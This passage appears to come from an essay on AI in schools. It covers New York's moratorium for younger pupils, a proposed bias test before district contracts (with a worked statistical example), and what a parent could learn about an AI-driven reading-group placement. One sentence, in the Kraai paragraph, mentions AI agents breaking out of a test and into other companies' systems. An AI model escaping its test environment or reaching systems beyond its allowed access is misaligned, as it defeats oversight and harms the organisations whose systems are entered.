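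Brizard's point about fairness would be stronger if there were better evidence that AI helps young children learn. The moratorium won't produce that evidence. New York promises to spend the year studying the technology, but its pilots are all in high schools, and the ban covers every younger pupil, so there will be no younger pupils using AI to compare with those who aren't. When the city's advisers report in April 2027, they will know little more than they did before about whether an AI tutor helps a ten-year-old. A small randomised trial in a few willing schools would have produced better evidence.

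Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board are signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium. In *What Playgrounds Can Teach Us About AI in Schools*, Nathan Kraai, who is responsible for innovation at a Massachusetts school, writes that the state is instead supporting lessons about AI from eighth grade, the last year that New York's moratorium covers. Kraai adds that parents have heard about AI agents breaking out of a test and into other companies' systems that summer. Those agents were not school chatbots, but Kraai understands why this distinction doesn't fully reassure a parent.

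### A bias test before any contract

Shauna Knox, a former official at the US Department of Education, argues in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (2026) that no tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children should be eligible for a district contract until it passes a bias test. She proposes this condition instead of a ban, and the test would be part of the privacy check that most districts already do before they buy a product.

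As in the Stanford study of essay feedback, an evaluator would give the tool nearly identical pieces of work, varying the pupil's name and the signs of background and speech in the writing, and compare its responses. The evaluator would also check what the tool teaches about people, such as which stereotypes it repeats. New York has no such test yet. Its review of new software covers privacy and security, and New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* promises to add bias and teaching effectiveness later.

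A district would have to decide how many pieces of work to use and how large a difference counts as failing. Suppose a program marks pairs of essays out of 6, the two essays in each pair differ only in the pupil's name, and the gap between their marks has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The uncertainty in the average gap depends on the number of pairs:

```
standard error with 400 pairs = 0.8 / √400 = 0.04
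standard error with 25 pairs  = 0.8 / √25  = 0.16
```

If the program takes an average of 0.1 points off essays with certain names, the larger test will probably detect the gap, because 0.1 is two and a half times its standard error, but the smaller test will probably miss it. A district that failed only products with a detectable gap would therefore reward suppliers for running small tests. The district should instead set the largest gap it will accept and require the supplier to show that the true gap is smaller.

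Changing an essay's speech patterns makes the test more realistic, since real essays contain such clues, but makes the result harder to interpret. If the reworded essay gets a lower mark, the cause might be bias or a legitimate grammar rule, and a teacher would have to judge which.

Knox goes too far in also arguing that a tool safe enough for the most vulnerable pupils is safe for all the others. A tutor that gives every child the same wrong answer would pass the comparison. The test is a good minimum requirement, and a district would need to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model.

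### One child's reading group

Suppose a school uses a program to sort eight-year-olds into two reading groups. A girl reads 46 words in a minute, and a neural network marks six of them as wrong, so her fluency score is 40. Her comprehension score is 56. The program averages the two scores and gets 48, just under the cut-off of 50, so it recommends the lower group. Her teacher accepts the recommendation, and a parent asks why she was placed there.

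| Where | What the parent could learn | Could the builder supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 86 | What part the program played and the main elements of the decision, from the school | Yes, if it gives the school the scores and the cut-off |
| EU, GDPR | How the program used her data, and perhaps what would have changed the result, if the teacher relied heavily on it | Yes, by recalculating |
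| England | The logic involved, under British data protection law, if the decision was automated | Yes, in general terms |
| New York City | The teacher's own reasons, because staff may not use AI to place pupils | Not needed |
| Los Angeles | Nothing extra, because the block is about pupils' use of generative AI | Not applicable |
| A district with Knox's test | Whether the program treats similar children alike | Yes, but this says nothing about her |

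The EU rights are less certain than the table suggests, because both depend on the decision being significant. A class level that lasts all year is probably significant, but a group that the teacher rearranges every few weeks may not be. The Commission would still count the program as high-risk if it recommended class levels. In England, the product safety standards would not help much, since they cover generative AI and this program only listens and scores. British courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but don't have to follow it.

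In both cities, American parents also have an older right under a federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, to inspect their child's education records and ask the school to explain them. They should be able to see the scores, and the recording too if the school has kept it as part of her record. The law doesn't entitle them to a different reading group. Some states limit how schools can use AI to make decisions about pupils. Klein reports that Utah has banned schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about learning, and Knox notes that in Oklahoma AI may not be the primary basis for a grade or for promoting or holding back a pupil. Neither law necessarily covers assigning a pupil to a reading group.

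The best answer the parent could get is that the student would have joined the higher group if the network had marked two of her words wrong instead of six. Her fluency score would have been 44 and the average would have been 50. The builder can work this out from the scoring rules without knowing how the network judges a word. The teacher can then listen to the six words in the recording and change the result if the network was wrong about four of them.

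This works because the builder divided the job into steps that people can check. If a single network had processed the girl's recording and produced only the words "lower group", the builder would not have the six words to replay. It could still alter the recording and see when the recommendation changed, but it might have to try hundreds of alterations and could not be sure it had found the one that mattered.
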